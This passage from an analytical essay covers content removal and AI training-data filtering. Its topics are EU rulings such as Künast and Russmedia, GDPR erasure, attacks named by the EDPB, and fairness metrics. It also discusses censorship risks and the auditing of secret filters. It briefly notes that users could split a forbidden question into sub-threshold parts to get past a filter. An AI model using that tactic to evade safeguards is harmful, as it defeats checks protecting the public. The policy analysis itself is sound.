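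The last question is whether a program or a person should apply the standard of sameness. In 2019 the EU court assumed that a host could match equivalent posts without assessing them. According to AFP, Meta says that automated comparison alone would not work for the Künast meme and that it would have to use moderators. If so, either the 2019 judgment does not cover some altered memes, or hosts must do the assessment that the judgment spared them.

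Meta may be right, because some posts about the meme correct it. Künast published a correction on Facebook in 2015. A post that shows the meme under the words "she never said this" contains her photograph, her name and the false sentence, but conveys the opposite message. A program that matches images would remove that post along with the meme, while a person who read the caption would keep it.

Bernhard and Nicolaus report that Künast said at the hearing that a private individual can't hire 30 people to search the world for posts with the same meaning. This is a strong reason to make Meta search, but a weaker reason to let Meta alone decide the doubtful cases, because it could find possible matches and leave someone else to rule on them. That would take longer, but a reviewer could rule once on each kind of alteration instead of on every copy.

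### What *Russmedia* adds

The *Russmedia* case began when someone used a woman's photograph without her consent in an advert for sexual services on a Romanian marketplace. Other users spread the advert further after the marketplace removed it. In December 2025 the EU court held that the marketplace operator is responsible for data protection in the adverts it publishes. Before publishing an advert that contains sensitive personal data, the operator must check that the advertiser is the person the data describes, that this person has consented, or that another legal exception applies.

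According to the law firm Loschelder (2026), these duties fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, so the liability exemption in the e-Commerce Directive does not cover them, and the exemption that replaced it in the Digital Services Act probably does not either.

This could change the Künast case considerably. The rule that a host need not make an independent assessment comes from the directive's ban on general monitoring. The first referred question is whether Meta is fully responsible under data protection law. If it is, it may be unable to rely on that rule for its data protection duties, and it might then have to judge posts that no court has examined. Victims would get faster protection, but Meta would have more control over the boundary and more reason to remove anything doubtful. The EU court has not yet answered, and it may treat a social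 network differently from a marketplace.

### Which information relates to Ruiz

The GDPR gives Ruiz a more direct route than a defamation case. Article 17, the right to erasure, lets people demand that a company delete their personal data on certain grounds, for example that the company processed it unlawfully or no longer needs it. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so the scope of her right depends on what "relating to" means.

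The EU's Court of Justice interpreted personal data broadly in its 2017 *Nowak* judgment. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The judges held that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. Nowak's answers were linked to him in all three ways, because they reflected what he knew, the examiners used them to assess him, and the result could affect his career. The examiner's comments related to both Nowak and the examiner. The exam questions did not count as Nowak's personal data.

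Knowledge can count as the same in three different respects: content, purpose and effect. Suppose a party official uses a model to find out whether Ruiz is healthy enough to stand again. The official learns that she stayed on ward 6, that the ward treats only epilepsy, and that epilepsy causes seizures. The official then drops her as a candidate, but would have done so for any serious illness, so the fact about seizures made no difference to the decision.

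| Information | Linked to Ruiz by content | By purpose | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz spent March 2019 on ward 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ward 6 treats only epilepsy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Epilepsy causes seizures | No | Yes | No |
| Ruiz won an election in 2021 | Yes | No | No |

A developer who goes by content would include Ruiz's election and miss the ward's speciality. A developer who goes by purpose or effect would include the speciality, but only because of how one official used it, which the developer could hardly have known in advance. The table also relies on a generous reading of the law to show this difference. Since the exam questions were not Nowak's data, a court might well say that a ward's speciality is not Ruiz's data.

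Even if information relates to her, she doesn't automatically have a right to have it removed. Article 17 makes an exception where processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, which would probably protect the fact that she won an election. The developer has to decide first whether the exception applies. If it refuses her request, it must normally tell her why within a month, and that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. A user who thinks the developer removed too much has no matching right under the GDPR, so excessive removals are harder to correct than wrongful refusals.

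### Erasure from a trained model

Regulators have had to consider whether a model contains personal data at all. One German state authority argued in July 2024 that a stored language model does not, so people's rights apply to what goes into the system and what comes out. In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said instead that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting that data from the model, or obtaining it by asking the model questions, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

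The opinion names several kinds of attack that a developer should test for, including regurgitation, in which the model repeats its training text, and attribute inference, in which someone works out a characteristic of a person. A model that refuses to state Ruiz's diagnosis but supplies both ward facts might pass the first test and fail the second. Including the second test moves the boundary from shared wording towards what can be inferred, and the regulator has to judge what an attacker could reasonably do.

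The Board says that if a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, regulators can order the developer to erase part of the training data or, where that is not possible, all of the data or the model itself. Such orders must be proportionate. These powers don't determine which of the seven candidates a developer should remove.

### Treating similar cases similarly

Computer scientists who study fairness ran into the same gap in 2012. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that an automated system is fair if it treats similar people similarly. They turned this into an inequality:

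*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *y* are any two people, and *M*(*x*) gives the probability of each outcome for *x*, such as getting a loan or not. *D* measures how much the probabilities for the two people differ, and *d* measures how different the people are for the task in question. The more similar two people are for that task, the closer their probabilities must be.

The same rule can apply to removal. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that a developer removes item *x*. The inequality becomes

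|*m*(*x*) − *m*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Suppose the developer is certain to remove Ruiz's diagnosis, so *m* = 1. If her stay on ward 6 is at a distance of 0.2 from the diagnosis, the chance of removing the stay must be at least 0.8, but at a distance of 0.9 it only has to be at least 0.1. Whoever sets *d* therefore largely decides what happens to the ward facts.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that finding such a metric is among the hardest parts of their proposal. They suggested that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. The company that runs the system would then pursue its own goals within the inequality. The division of work is similar in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, where an outside authority specifies what counts as alike and the company applies it.

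The inequality can't replace that authority. A developer who removes everything or nothing satisfies it under any metric, because all items then have the same chance of removal. The philosopher Will Fleisher made this kind of objection in 2021, arguing that treating similar people alike isn't enough for fairness, since one can treat them all badly. He also argued that a metric learned from people's judgments may reproduce their biases, and that choosing a metric requires moral judgments that the inequality was supposed to help with. Some values may not fit on a single scale, plausibly including Ruiz's privacy and a patient's need to know what ward 6 is for.

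Most removal rules also break the inequality, because they have a sharp threshold. If two clues at a distance of 0.01 fall on opposite sides of it, one is removed and the other is kept, so their chances of removal differ by 1. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by making outcomes partly random. That might be acceptable for choosing who sees an advert, but a developer who removed stays like Ruiz's with a probability of 0.8 would leave one patient in five exposed by chance. A sharp threshold with a good appeal procedure seems better than random removal, even though it treats some nearly identical items differently.

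### The same tools in a censor's hands

Whoever has this authority may use it in bad faith. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that methods for keeping harmful output from users work just as well for censorship. A filter that removes bomb-making instructions can remove information about a massacre in the same way, and better filters make both easier.

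Some governments and companies already set this boundary. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers must also have 20,000 to 70,000 questions ready to test whether answers are "safe". Chinese rules forbid content that harms "the nation's image", a category officials can widen without changing the rule's wording. In the United States, Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, announced plans to "fix" answers he disagreed with. The model's tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to its hidden instructions.

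These cases weaken the argument for simply letting a public authority set the boundary. The table above would put a regulator that answers to independent courts in the same row as one that answers to a ruling party. Censorship can also affect people outside the country that imposes it. Ball and Hackemann cite findings that Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because Chinese censors had already filtered the available training text. They also warn that companies may apply the strictest country's rules to everyone to save money. The EU court's willingness to allow worldwide orders raises a milder version of this problem, since people elsewhere may lose access to a post under a law they had no part in making.

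Ball and Hackemann discuss some of the good replies to the warning. A government that wants to censor AI has cruder methods, such as banning foreign models. Democracies have constitutions and courts to limit abuse, though these help only where a state can check what a company has done. Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards can help criminals and harm vulnerable users.

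They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. The second condition is especially useful here because it concerns how the decision is made. Two developers could remove the same facts about ward 6, one after a request that an auditor can inspect and the other as a favour to the hospital's owner, and comparing their models would not show which developer had done the favour.

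One of their remedies is to keep many competing models available. This works well when too much is removed from one model, because a patient who gets no answer about ward 6 can ask another. But it works badly when too little is removed, because Ruiz would have to send her request to every developer, much as Künast had to report every copy, and an attacker could get from a single unfiltered model what all the others withhold.

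### Secrecy and speed

There are serious reasons to set the boundary for dangerous knowledge in private. Readers can learn from a published list of filter terms what specialists consider most hazardous, and users who know the exact threshold can more easily split a forbidden question into parts that each fall below it. Open procedures can also be slow. Künast sued in April 2021, and five and a half years later the courts had still not finally decided what Meta must remove. A developer who discovers that a model is helping someone make a weapon can't wait that long.

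A developer can keep the filter's list of terms secret from everyone but auditors and still publish who set the boundary, for what purpose, and how often the filter removes harmless text. Ball and Hackemann suggest that developers release details of their methods and data at least to independent auditors. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays would be a weak check, so someone else should appoint the auditor.

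Whether an emergency justifies restricting a model before review depends on the method. Ball and Hackemann point out that hidden instructions and output filters need few resources and are easy to change, whereas filtering the training data takes enormous computing power and has the deepest effect on what a model knows. An emergency justifies a quick restriction on a model's answers, because the developer can lift it if a reviewer disagrees. It does little to justify an unreviewed training filter, because developers plan these filters before training begins and can't easily undo them afterwards.

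Outsiders can also check part of a secret boundary without seeing it. Ball and Hackemann call for tests of suppressed information that work without the developer's cooperation. To test a biology filter, outsiders could ask the model about vaccines, gene therapy and the history of epidemics, and compare its answers with those of other models. This would reveal much of the damage to harmless related subjects without helping anyone find the dangerous ones. It could not show whether the filter had missed something hazardous, so auditors with access to the list would have to check that.
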